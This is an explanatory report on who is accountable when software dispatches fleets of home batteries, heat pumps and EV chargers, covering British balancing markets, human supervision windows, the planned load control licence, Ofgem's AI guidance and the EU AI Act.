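# Accountability in automated dispatch of batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles: limits, human supervision and audit trails

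## How software dispatches batteries, heat pumps and electric cars

Automated dispatch is the use of software to decide when home batteries, heat pumps and electric-car chargers draw power from the grid, and when batteries return it. Each device is a distributed energy resource, meaning that it is small, close to the consumer and remotely controllable. A company called an aggregator runs thousands of them as one fleet and sells their combined flexibility, which is the ability to shift electricity use, storage or generation in time in response to market signals or a grid operator's requests. The aggregator's software issues new instructions every few minutes, too many for people to approve each one. People instead set the goal and the limits in advance, step in when something looks wrong and keep records. This raises the practical question of whether somebody identifiable is still accountable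 for what the fleet does.

### Why grids buy flexibility

Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, or the frequency of the current drifts. The system operator keeps the whole grid in balance. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), and its *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* states that its licence requires it to keep the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz. Operators used to balance grids mainly by turning large power stations up and down. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, and renewables made up 52.1% of Britain's generation in 2025, according to government figures in Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). Balancing now takes far more interventions. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that instructions from NESO's control room grew tenfold between December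 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

The network equipment serving a neighbourhood can overload even when the national grid has power to spare. *Distribution Grid Orchestration* (Vaidya, Patel and De Martini, 2024), a paper for the US Department of Energy, describes staggering when cars charge so that the utility need not replace this equipment.

A single household has too little capacity to sell on its own, so aggregators combine the devices of many households. NESO, for example, sets a minimum contract of 1 MW for Quick Reserve, one of its faster balancing services, and it takes 200 home batteries of 5 kW to reach that. Aggregators sell to the system operator, to buyers on the wholesale market and, in some places, to local networks. E-world's *Should Suppliers Be Doing More to Balance the Grid?* concerns Kraken, a company whose platform energy suppliers use to control customers' devices,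 and divides the income into grid services, energy trading and charges that the supplier avoids. New Power's *NESO wants consumers and businesses to join Balancing Market* gives examples of the physical actions behind that income, such as charging cars faster when generation is high, prewarming a home with its heat pump, or pausing a charger and exporting from a battery when demand is high.

British households only recently gained fuller access to the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which NESO pays participants, traditionally power stations and wind farms, to change their output or demand close to real time. Octopus Energy, a supplier, entered part of its fleet of managed cars in September 2023 under relaxed metering rules. NESO counts this as the first formal participation by home chargers. After further trials, NESO dropped the requirement for specialist meters, as it announced in *Millions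 of British households and businesses free to reap rewards*. NESO reports that car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries have had access to the market since March 2026.

The running example is an aggregator with 20,000 home batteries (5 kW and 10 kWh each), 30,000 car chargers (7 kW each) and 10,000 heat pumps (2 kW each). Their ratings add up to 330 MW: 100 MW of batteries, 210 MW of chargers and 20 MW of heat pumps. That total is an upper limit because it counts every car as plugged in and charging. The batteries together hold 200 MWh, enough for two hours at full power. Every five minutes the aggregator re-optimises, meaning it reruns its planning software with fresh data and replaces the old plan.

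Real fleets have reached this scale. Base Power's *ADER progress update* (2026) reports that the company brought 250 MW of home batteries online in Texas in a year and was installing 35 MW a month. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) listed more than 270,000 controllable devices totalling 1.7 GW, and Kraken now advertises that it optimises over 400,000 devices every day.

### One decision, from data to payment

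Britain trades electricity in half-hour periods, 48 a day, according to *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* from Elexon, which administers the market's settlement. One example is the period from 17:30 to 18:00 on a cold weekday.

Dispatch software first collects data on how full each battery is, which cars are plugged in and how warm each house is. Much of this data comes indirectly rather than straight from the device. Kraken, for example, typically connects to a manufacturer's cloud service and adds live smart-meter readings over the home's Wi-Fi.

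Forecasting models then estimate prices, solar output and household use. Feldman's *Meet the Models* describes the deep-learning models behind the dispatch software that Uplight sells to utilities. They are trained on meter data, device telemetry, weather and past events, and they predict how one home's load would respond to an event with a given start time and length. Better forecasts can also lower grid costs. Xinhua reports that a start-up, Open Climate Fix, halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and saved £30 million a year in reserve costs.

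The optimiser is the software that turns forecasts, prices and limits into a plan for each device. In *Residential Battery Pooling Under Backup Commitments*, Anunrojwong and Zhang (2026) tested a common method, model predictive control, on a week of data from 543 homes with Base Power batteries. Every 15 minutes, their controller plans the next 24 hours in quarter-hour steps, so that the first step takes later conditions into account. It chooses the plan with the highest forecast margin for the provider, which is retail revenue plus export income, minus the cost of imported power, its delivery and credits to solar owners. The plan must stay within each battery's physical limits and keep an energy reserve for each home. The controller carries out only the first step, then reads the new state of the batteries, updates the forecasts and plans again.

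For its plan, the software calculates the energy in a battery after each interval as the energy before it, plus what charging adds after losses, minus what discharging removes. Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, assume about 95% efficiency in both charging and discharging. At that efficiency, a battery that discharges at 5 kW for five minutes delivers 0.42 kWh and uses 0.44 kWh of its stored energy.

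Some details that look purely technical involve judgement. A plan that ends after 24 hours gives no reason to leave energy in the battery at the end, so Anunrojwong and Zhang credit leftover energy at the median forecast cost of the imports it would avoid. Someone has to choose the size of this credit, and the higher it is, the fuller the software would keep the batteries.

A plan becomes a commitment when the company submits it to the market. Suppose the optimiser finds that the batteries can export 60 MW from 17:30. By gate closure at 16:30, one hour ahead, the company must tell NESO what it plans to produce or consume. It can also submit bids and offers, which set its prices for departing from that plan, and NESO accepts the ones it needs. After gate closure, the company should keep to the plan unless NESO instructs otherwise. The software continues to re-optimise within these limits.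 If 500 batteries lose their connection, for example, it has to find the missing 2.5 MW among the rest.

The commitment reaches a home as a setpoint, which is an instruction to one device, such as "discharge at 3 kW". The instruction may pass through several organisations. Vaidya and colleagues, for example, describe arrangements in which a utility dispatches devices through an aggregator and then through the manufacturer. Each link can delay or lose the instruction, and each company has only part of the record of what happened.

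The device may not respond because a driver has left early, a customer has overridden the pause, or the connection is down. Vemula and Gajula allowed for lost connections by training their controllers with up to 10% communication dropout in each interval. Market units also send NESO a live signal of their power and stored energy. NESO's *BM Operational Metering Changes for Small-Scale Aggregated Assets* (2026) links this signal to dispatch decisions and to catching faults before they disturb the frequency.

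Payment depends on meter readings collected later. Elexon compares the metered volume with the contracted volume, adjusted for accepted bids and offers, and settles the difference, called the imbalance. If the batteries deliver 50 MW for the half-hour instead of 60 MW, the company is 5 MWh short and has to buy that energy at the imbalance price. Elexon's guide, written when National Grid still ran the system, describes four recalculations over 14 months as better data arrive. The household may not see any of these calculations. Base Power tells customers in *Understanding how Base charges and discharges its batteries* that its grid income reaches them as low rates and affordable backup power.

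### How much time each stage leaves for a person

The example fleet runs its optimiser 288 times a day. At one setpoint per device per run, that makes 17.3 million instructions a day. Reading them all would take 200 people, each reading one instruction a second around the clock, with no time to think about any of them. People can only usefully act on something larger than a single setpoint, such as an offer to the market or the fleet's total output, and how well they can do this depends on the stage.

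NESO buys frequency response, the service that corrects small and sudden deviations in frequency, in a day-ahead auction. The full need is not known a day ahead, and Silverstone, in a NESO document, proposes buying more in real time. The two fastest of these services are Dynamic Containment, for the moments after a fault, and Dynamic Moderation, for volatile periods when no fault has occurred. In both, a unit must start to respond within half a second of a change in frequency and reach full delivery within one second. A five-minute optimiser is too slow for this, so the equipment has to follow a rule that people installed beforehand, and the optimiser can only decide how much capacity to set aside for it.

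Setting capacity aside affects dispatch for hours. Dynamic Regulation, a slower service, requires providers with limited energy to be able to sustain delivery for 60 minutes. A battery in the example fleet that offers 5 kW of discharge must therefore keep at least 5 kWh in reserve, half of what it can store.

The reserve services fall between these extremes. NESO's *Quick Reserve* requires full delivery one minute after an instruction starts. NESO (2025) designed Slow Reserve for use after a large loss of generation or demand, to bring frequency back to within 0.2 hertz of its target in 15 minutes. The last column below is inferred from these times.

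| Stage | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead auction | Hours | Read the offer, question it, change it |
| Half-hourly plan | Until gate closure, one hour before delivery | Check the fleet's totals and reject an odd one |
| Slow Reserve | 15 minutes to restore frequency | Notice a failed response and call on other devices |
| Re-optimisation in the example fleet | 5 minutes | Watch totals and alarms, stop the software |
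| Quick Reserve | 1 minute to full delivery | At most, stop it |
| Dynamic Regulation | Starts within 2 seconds, full in 10 | Nothing until it is over |
| Dynamic Containment and Dynamic Moderation | Starts within 0.5 seconds, full in 1 | Nothing until it is over |
| Settlement | Up to 14 months | Reconstruct events and dispute the bill |

Market rules can lengthen or shorten these windows. Companies can now trade until the half-hour begins, so one that spots a bad forecast at 17:00 can still correct its position by buying or selling before 17:30. NESO consulted in early 2026 on moving that deadline earlier, to gate closure, according to Cornwall Insight's *Comment on NESO's Reformed National Pricing proposal*. Companies would then lose the last hour for correcting a contracted position, during which the example fleet's optimiser runs 12 times.

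### The kinds of software in use

The simplest dispatch software follows fixed rules, such as charging after midnight or stopping exports if the local voltage climbs too high. Vaidya and colleagues count the automatic functions of modern inverters (the electronics that connect a battery or solar panel to the grid) as rules of this kind, and utilities can update these settings by season. Commercial battery fleets also use rules for exceptional conditions. Tesla's Storm Watch, as Vemula and Gajula describe it, charges home batteries towards full during qualifying weather alerts. Anyone can read such a rule before it runs and predict what it will do.

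In their own accounts, commercial operators mainly describe using mathematical optimisation fed by learned forecasts. Uplight combines its deep-learning forecasts with an optimisation engine that schedules every device in the fleet. The engine starts some homes in the first hour of an event and others in the second or third, because a house with its air conditioning turned down contributes less as it warms. Feldman reports that this cut the variance of the load reduction by as much as 94% across a four-hour event in a summer 2024 pilot with a North American utility, though this is the vendor's best figure from a single pilot. Tesla lists machine learning, forecasting, optimisation and real-time control as the parts of its Autonomous Control software, and runs virtual power plants of thousands of home batteries on the same platform as its largest installations. For those large installations,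 Tesla's *Autobidder* places the market bids automatically while in-house engineers provide "performance oversight". The British aggregator Flexitricity gives less detail, but acknowledges in *AI in Energy* that it uses AI in its optimisation tools and describes bringing it in alongside its risk and compliance staff. A person can read the objective and limits of this type of software in advance, but the plan changes at every run.

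In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes a controller that sets the power of a home battery and a car charger every 15 minutes from seven inputs, including the price, the hour and the charge in each battery. A separate safety layer corrects setpoints, and each correction affects the reward. The controller learned from the records of an older rule-based system, without a simulator of the house. It learned a large set of numerical weights, so people find out how it behaves mainly by testing it.

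The evidence for reinforcement learning in homes still comes from research. Mulayim (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, called its practical use in home heating and cooling "largely undemonstrated", then tested it on a real heat pump. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of heating energy compared with a constant thermostat setting, and model predictive control saved 18.1%. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 3% to 38% and 4% to 31%, overlap too much to show which method is better. Mulayim estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a third less engineering effort in the next house, but also reported difficulty starting the controller safely.

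Vemula and Gajula's simulation of Houston homes gave less encouraging results. They measured how often a battery powered its household through the first five hours of an outage, or through the whole outage if it was shorter. They trained ten reinforcement learning controllers with a penalty for failing to do this, and the controllers' success rates ranged from 31.1% to 96.3% of outages. All ten earned less than an ordinary optimiser with a fixed 20% reserve, and three also protected households less often than it did. None of the operators above mentions reinforcement learning in its description, though Tesla's term "machine learning" could include it.

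An agent built on a language model takes a goal in ordinary language, uses forecasting or trading tools and chooses its own next step. The operators' accounts do not describe such an agent choosing setpoints. The UK government's document describes AI agents for every asset on the grid coordinating in real time, but it calls this a "deliberately stretching scenario" and does not specify language models. It describes a milder scenario as plausible over the next two to five years, in which AI spreads through the energy system while governance and accountability stay as they are.

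### What accountability means

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not they caused it. For example, if a manufacturer's cloud service fails at two in the morning and leaves a driver's car at 30% charge, the aggregator that promised a fully charged car by seven still has to explain what happened and put it right. Legal liability, meaning whether a court or a contract can force someone to pay, is separate and depends on the law and on each company's legal role. An aggregator whose terms exclude compensation may not have to pay the driver but is still accountable for explaining the failure.

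British market rules already distinguish between who submits data, who is responsible for it and who bears a loss. A trading company can authorise an agent to submit its contract volumes, but Elexon holds the company responsible for their accuracy, even if the agent made the error. After the deadline, an error stands unless the settlement process itself failed. When a company defaults on its imbalance charges, the other companies in the market share the loss in proportion.

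Automated dispatch makes accountability harder because the software chooses the actions, while people choose its objective and set its limits before it runs. The human choices are often easy to trace. In the study by Anunrojwong and Zhang, raising the longest backup promise from 2 hours to 24 lowered the provider's margin from $11.06 to $10.79 per home per week when each home ran separately. Whoever sets that promise can be asked to justify giving up 27 cents per home per week in return for more protection.

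Responsibility is harder to assign when the software stays within its limits and the outcome is still bad. Base Power's *Battery operations, explained* states that the company never discharges a battery below the customer's reserve. A provider can keep such a commitment and still leave a household without power, because the reserve may be too small for the outage that follows. In Vemula and Gajula's simulation, a fixed 20% reserve met the five-hour test in 75% of outages.

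The government document also warns that in its future scenario, people may remain formally accountable without being able to see the information the software uses. It suggests that instead of asking "who made that decision?", people will ask how the system was set up to make such decisions. That question already applies to much simpler software. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026), a trained controller ran a simulated heat pump before dawn, then left it idle for 17 hours while the house cooled from 23.9 °C to 20.0 °C, the lower limit of the permitted comfort band. Nobody wrote that plan, and it broke no limit. If a resident complained of a cold evening, whoever set the lower limit at 20 °C and let the software use the whole band would have to explain it.

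## Deciding who answers for each part of the system

A resident with a cold house can get an explanation only if someone has already decided who is responsible for the temperature limit. Up to seven parties are involved in a single instruction to one device, and each controls, knows and can stop different things. The table shows a typical division of responsibilities, but contracts can change it, and one company often fills several roles, as when an energy supplier is also the aggregator.

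| Party | Controls | Knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Enrolment, plug-in times, comfort and reserve settings | The household's plans and needs | One device, by an override |
| Aggregator | The objective, the fleet's limits, offers to the market | The state of the fleet, its contracts and prices | All its own dispatch |
| Optimiser supplier | The algorithm and its updates | How the software reaches a plan | A hosted service or a new release |
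| Device maker | Firmware, built-in safety limits, often the cloud link | Faults in its products across every fleet | Any command that passes through its cloud |
| Energy supplier | The tariff | Meter readings and bills | The tariff, but not the device |
| Network operator | Limits on local connections | The load on local cables and transformers | Power flows on its own network |
| System operator | The market instructions it issues | National frequency and each market unit's total | Its own instructions |

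A company that can stop part of the system does not always know the consequences of doing so. A device maker that shuts down its cloud service can cut off thousands of batteries without knowing that an aggregator has sold their output for the next half-hour. The system operator would see a market unit fall short but would not know which homes had dropped out.

### One owner for each decision

Suppose the aggregator in the running example holds the customer contracts, rents its optimiser from a software supplier and reaches many devices through their makers' cloud services. The next table shows one way to divide responsibility. Each row has a single owner, and a real company would write the names of a person and a deputy beside each job title.

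| Decision | Owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Aggregator's commercial director | How much market income justifies extra battery wear |
| Household limits | Aggregator's customer director | A 2 kWh reserve in each battery, a car charged by seven |
| Fleet limits | Aggregator's head of grid operations | The largest change in total power in one five-minute run |
| Market commitments | Aggregator's head of trading | The 60 MW export from 17:30 |
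| Device safety limits | Device maker's head of product safety | The temperature at which a battery refuses to discharge |
| Local network limits | Network operator's control manager | An export cap on one street |
| Model changes | Aggregator's head of engineering | Putting a new forecasting model into service |
| Emergency stop | Aggregator's duty manager | Halting the optimiser and starting the fallback schedule |
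| Restart | Aggregator's head of grid operations | Confirming that the fault has gone |

The owner of a part of the system does not have to do the work on it. The software supplier writes and tests a new forecasting model, but the aggregator's head of engineering decides whether it goes live, because the aggregator knows what it has promised to households and the market. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, takes the same view of bought-in software. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) calls it a well-established principle that an organisation cannot outsource responsibility or accountability for safety, security, fairness or sustainability. A contract can still require the supplier to compensate the aggregator for a faulty release.

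The duty manager holds the emergency stop because the fleet runs all night and someone on shift may have to act without ringing a director first. If the duty manager halts the fleet at 17:35, the head of trading has to account for the undelivered part of the 60 MW. The person whose results suffer from a stop therefore does not decide whether to make one.

Two of the owners work outside the aggregator, which cannot set the temperature at which a battery protects itself or the capacity of a cable. The aggregator's head of grid operations must still make sure the optimiser has the current values for both. If a network operator lowers the export cap on a street and the optimiser never receives the new value, both companies need to know when the network operator sent it and whether and when the aggregator received it.

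In its guidance, Ofgem asks for much of this in general terms, including clear roles, named owners for risks, control over changes and enough authority for decision makers to act. The guidance does not list the decisions that need an owner.

### Great Britain's load control licence

British law is about to set part of the division of responsibility. The government plans to require a licence from Ofgem for load control, the remote adjustment of the electricity flowing into or out of a smart appliance. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's decisions of August 2026 and responds to 34 replies to its consultation.

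The licence covers two activities. A load controller creates the signal that adjusts a device, or changes a signal to alter its effect on the device. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the consumer under which somebody sends those signals. The example aggregator does both. It would pay £1,650 to apply, while a company that does only one would pay £1,100, according to Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), the regulator's plan for running the scheme.

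Load controllers must follow the industry's technical codes, check the effects of their instructions and meet cyber-security requirements, which are stricter above 300 MW. The example fleet's total rating exceeds that threshold. Flexibility service providers must treat customers fairly, recommend suitable services, let customers leave on reasonable terms and keep exit fees within their direct economic loss. They must also handle complaints and join the Energy Ombudsman's scheme for settling disputes. Every licensee must have adequate finances and fit and proper senior staff, and must own or have enforceable rights over the assets it depends on. A company that rents its optimiser would therefore need a binding contract for it.

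Of 31 respondents, 14 agreed with the draft definition of a load controller, 11 disagreed and 6 were neutral. Several feared that it would cover ordinary optimisation against a household's tariff. In response, the government narrowed the definition. It dropped a clause about controlling when a signal is sent, because the signals carry their own timing, and limited the clause about changing a signal to companies that intend to alter what the device does. The department's worked cases show what the definition now covers.

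| Action | Counts as load control? |
|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a charger to stop until midnight | Yes, as an instruction |
| An aggregator caps a device at 5 kW from 17:00 to 19:00 | Yes, as a constraint |
| An intermediary alters the power level or time in a message | Yes |
| A company sends prices or weather data and the device makes its own plan | No, as an incentive |
| A communications provider queues or reroutes messages | No |
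| A manufacturer sends a firmware update that leaves the device's response unchanged | No |

A company is a load controller if it decides what a device will do, so some outcomes have no licensed decision maker. If a supplier offers cheap power from midnight and 30,000 chargers each schedule themselves to start then, the supplier has sent only an incentive. It answers for the tariff under its supply licence, but it is not a load controller. Where the maker's cloud software plans what the device will do, the department accepts that the maker is instructing the device, but proposes to exempt the maker from licensing if it acts solely for the consumer's benefit.

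The duty to check instructions also has limits. It requires load controllers to consider how their instructions could affect appliances, consumers and the grid, and to rely on trusted, validated data. Of 25 respondents, 14 agreed with the draft and 6 disagreed. Critics said that "unintended or adverse consequences" was too broad, particularly when a controller cannot see the state of the network or of somebody else's system. The department replied that it wants companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, and does not intend to hold them accountable for matters beyond their reasonable control. Accountability for an automatically controlled fleet therefore depends largely on which risks count as foreseeable. The cold house is clearly foreseeable, since anybody who sets a comfort band can expect the optimiser to use all of it.

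The licence is weaker on records. Ofgem will be able to demand information, and licensees must volunteer relevant information about compliance risks and potential harm to consumers, but the condition on providing information doesn't say how long they must keep data. Of 24 respondents, 21 supported the draft, though a few thought minimum periods might become necessary. A company could therefore have to answer Ofgem's questions about an event without being required under that condition to have kept the data needed to answer them.

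#### Dates and exemptions

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero intends to open licence applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory in March 2028. It had first hoped to open applications by the end of 2026, according to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before the requirement can take effect, as the draft of *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026) sets out. Once it does, unlicensed load control will be an offence.

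Ofgem has given itself nine months to decide each application. If it misses that deadline, the applicant receives a licence automatically, so a company that applies by the end of May 2027 will get a decision or a licence before the requirement begins. Ofgem originally rejected automatic licences because it wanted to learn about the risks of a new market. It changed its mind after companies pointed out that regulatory delays could force them to stop trading. The drawback is that a company could hold a licence before Ofgem has finished judging whether it is fit to have one.

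An energy supplier that is licensed to serve households and offers load control as part of a tariff can be excused from the new load control licence's financial, management and consumer-protection conditions, because its supply licence has similar ones. It must still hold a load control licence and meet all the duties of a load controller. The concession applies only if the same legal entity holds the supply licence and the customer's flexibility contract, so a supplier that sells flexibility through a subsidiary would not qualify. Consumer groups warned Ofgem of gaps in protection, and a company that is not a supplier complained of an unfair advantage. Ofgem replied that it had seen no evidence of harm and could withdraw the concession.

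In a separate notice under the same programme, also from August 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero proposed three exemptions and invited comments until 7 September. The first covers appliances outside the scheme, which is limited to heating, home batteries, private electric cars, their chargers and equipment that controls them. The second covers flexibility service providers whose customers are all larger businesses. The third covers companies that control devices only to benefit the consumer, not to provide services to grid operators or wholesale traders.

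That third exemption depends on a company's business relationships as well as its actions. A manufacturer that shifts a battery's charging to suit its owner's tariff would need no licence, but it would need one if it signed a contract allowing an aggregator to sell the same flexibility to NESO. A company that itself trades in the wholesale markets or serves a grid operator would also need one, even if nobody could prove a link between that activity and the devices it controls. Ofgem therefore doesn't have to establish why a particular battery charged at a particular time, but one company could need a licence while another whose fleet behaves identically does not.

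The department also asked whether to exempt small companies, and suggested thresholds of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW. The highest is equivalent to 7,000 devices at 5 kW each, and the example fleet is far above it. The department's internal analysis suggests that the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, though it describes the evidence as limited. The department expects an incident at one small controller to stay local and brief, but acknowledges a greater risk where the devices are concentrated in one area. Exempting small flexibility service providers as well would remove their customers' protection under the licence.

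### When one company holds the contract and another sends the signal

Suppose the aggregator sells its service under its own name but pays a second company to dispatch the devices. The aggregator is the flexibility service provider and the second company is the load controller. A driver finds the car charged to only 30% at 7 a.m. because the load controller's software scheduled the charging too late.

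The driver complains to the aggregator, which must deal with the complaint and, if the two cannot agree, take part in the Ombudsman's process. The aggregator cannot just refer the driver to the load controller. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero considers the company that manages the consumer's contract the most appropriate one to hold accountable for consumer protection, and 22 of 31 respondents supported the draft definition behind this view. If a shop or car brand sells the service under its own label, the terms must make clear which flexibility service provider the customer has contracted with.

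The load controller has separate duties to Ofgem. If the same scheduling fault had switched thousands of cars on together, Ofgem could ask whether the controller had taken reasonable steps to check its instructions, even if no customer had complained. The contract between the two companies determines who pays. It also has to give the aggregator access to the dispatch records, which the aggregator needs to explain to the driver what happened.

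The scheme relies heavily on such contracts when a customer switches provider. The department asked whether load controllers should share the duty not to obstruct customers who want to leave. Eight of 25 respondents said yes, arguing that a controller can obstruct the move by keeping its connection to the device. Thirteen said no, many of them because load controllers do not normally have contracts with consumers. The department agreed with the majority, made the flexibility service provider solely responsible and told it to secure the controller's cooperation through a commercial agreement. This gives the customer one company to deal with, but it works less well if a small provider has little bargaining power over a controller that also manufactures the device.

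Responsibility is harder to assign when an instruction passes through several companies. Every company that deliberately changes a signal's effect is a load controller, so one instruction may have two or three. A manufacturer that only translates messages into a format its device can read is not a load controller. Because the test is about purpose, mistakenly translating "discharge at 3 kW" into "charge at 3 kW" would not seem to make it one. The customer can still complain to the flexibility service provider. If the error affects the grid, however, the licensed controller has sent a correct signal, and the manufacturer that garbled it holds no licence for translating it. Product law or a contract might make the manufacturer answerable for the error, but the load control licence probably would not.

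It is also unclear which optimiser suppliers need a licence. On the most natural reading of the definition, a supplier needs one if it runs the software as a service and issues the setpoints, because it is then creating signals, but not if it sells a program for the aggregator to run. Many real arrangements fall between these two. Respondents repeatedly asked for clearer boundaries in services involving several companies, and Ofgem has promised a self-assessment guide. Until the scheme starts, these consultation replies are the main evidence on whether it will keep responsibility clear.

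### Ofgem's guidance on artificial intelligence

The load control licence does not depend on what kind of software chooses the signal. Ofgem deals with AI separately, in its guidance of 13 May 2026. That guidance defines AI broadly to cover computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, and it names the control of battery storage as an example.

Ofgem holds organisations responsible for the consequences of their use of AI. Board members should be accountable, have ultimate oversight and be responsible for delegating, so they need enough competence to question what they are told. Smaller companies may use less formal arrangements. If a system's workings are opaque, the organisation using it has to decide whether it can tolerate the uncertainty that remains after testing and safeguards. Ofgem also warns that IT directors and managers may be personally responsible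 under competition law.

The guidance recommends supply-chain contracts that allocate risks and state who is legally liable. Users should be able to find out where a product contains AI, how it can fail and how to recognise a wrong result. To apply this, an aggregator could add a contract clause requiring its software supplier to disclose known failures and announce model changes before they take effect.

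Software that controls physical devices can damage the devices and the system connected to them. Ofgem gives the example of an inappropriate shutdown that cascades. It suggests assessing risks over the system's whole life, adding guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, and training operators to recognise a malfunction and intervene. It does not say how quickly operators should be able to intervene, or how large a fleet must be to need stronger measures.

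The 2026 edition has more on explainability than the first, published a year earlier. Ofgem added a practice on the subject after holding workshops in January and February 2026. Organisations should keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions in enough detail for others to review them where necessary, and should give people a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong. They do not have to publish their code or data. For the uncharged car, a useful explanation would identify the forecast, price and limit that led the software to wait, and might show what it would have done with a different departure time.

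All of this guidance is good practice and creates no new legal duties. Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for AI, and those rules prevail where the guidance conflicts with them. A company that breaks a licence condition cannot use its AI's actions as a defence, and the penalty can reach 10% of turnover. Energy suppliers already have such conditions. An independent aggregator without a supply licence will have no load control licence conditions to meet until March 2028, although competition, data protection and market rules already apply to it. The guidance qualifies most of its recommendations with the word "proportionate", which leaves a company considerable room to decide that a minimal record is enough.

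### Whether the EU AI Act covers dispatch software

The European Union has chosen binding rules for AI, but they may not cover most dispatch software. Its AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The classification therefore depends on what the software is for.

For the Act to apply, a commercial battery optimiser must first count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation, so a conventional optimiser with hand-written forecasts might fall outside the Act. One that uses deep-learning forecasts or reinforcement learning would be much harder to exclude.

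The system must then be a safety component. The Act defines this as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

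An optimiser that decides when to charge batteries for profit does not fit that description well, because the fleet depends on it for ordinary dispatch. It could arguably meet the second half of the definition, since a fault in a large fleet could overload a transformer or leave somebody's medical equipment without backup power. The optimiser probably falls outside the high-risk class, but a supplier that advertises it as protection against overloads would find that harder to argue.

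An AI guardrail that blocks instructions that would overheat a cable or battery is a much stronger candidate for high-risk classification. The Act could then regulate the safeguard more strictly than the profit-maximising software it restrains. A company could avoid this by building the guardrail from fixed rules written by engineers, which would probably not count as AI. The Act also makes an exception for listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document why the exception applies.

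If a system is high-risk, the Act divides duties between its provider and its deployer. The provider, which is the software supplier in the running example, develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which is the aggregator, uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and so that it logs events automatically. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

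Keeping logs for six months is more than the British licence condition requires, but it would not cover every dispute. British electricity settlement, for instance, continues for 14 months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might not have them for the final recalculation of its bill.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, they postponed the duties to 2 August 2028. Separate EU rules on energy trading apply to automated bids whether or not the optimiser is high-risk.

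### The United States and Australia

American and Australian market rules assign responsibility first to the company that deals with the market. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional market operators to admit aggregations of small devices. The aggregator is the operator's single point of contact and is responsible for managing, dispatching, metering and settling the devices in its fleet. The market rules must also let local utilities override dispatch when their own network is at risk. The order does not apply to the main Texas market, where Base Power runs its batteries.

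In Australia's National Electricity Market, a registered participant, usually the household's energy retailer, is financially responsible for the point where a home connects to the grid and settles with the market operator for the power that flows through it. An independent aggregator may control a battery while the retailer pays for the imbalance it causes, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Market rules in Australia and the United States do not decide who must explain to a driver why a car was not charged. That depends on the customer's contract, consumer law and, in the United States, state regulators.

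## Writing the limits before the software runs

Because an optimiser works only with numbers, somebody has to turn a contractual promise to charge a driver's car into an amount of energy, a deadline and a rule for nights when the deadline cannot be met. Each of these is a predefined limit, a bound that people set on the software before it runs. The optimiser applies each limit at every run, even if the limit is wrong.

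### What each limit protects

The software must never break a hard limit, but it may break a soft limit at a stated penalty. The table gives plausible limits for the example fleet.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who may change it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery temperature and charge range | Device maker | Device maker, through new firmware | Hard |
| Battery wear | Aggregator's commercial director, within the warranty | Commercial director | Soft, with a hard yearly total |
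| Backup reserve | Customer, above the aggregator's minimum | Customer, at any time | Hard |
| Car's charge and ready-by time | Customer | Customer, at any time | Soft |
| Room temperature | Customer | Customer, at any time | Soft |
| Import and export on one street | Network operator | Network operator, by the hour if needed | Hard |
| Volume sold and daily loss | Aggregator's finance director | Finance director, but not the traders | Hard |

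The optimiser needs its own copy of the limits that the device maker builds into the firmware, and that copy has to match how the device behaves. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), for example, models a car charger whose maximum power of 7.4 kW falls as the car's battery fills. If the plan were based on 7.4 kW throughout, the car would finish charging late.

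Wear is harder to express as one number. Suppose the warranty on a 10 kWh battery covers 30,000 kWh of discharge over ten years. That averages 8.2 kWh a day, a little less than one full discharge. A daily limit at that level would restrict the battery on the few days when its output is worth most. A yearly limit of 3,000 kWh, combined with a wear cost for each kWh discharged, lets the optimiser use the battery less on ordinary days and more on valuable ones.

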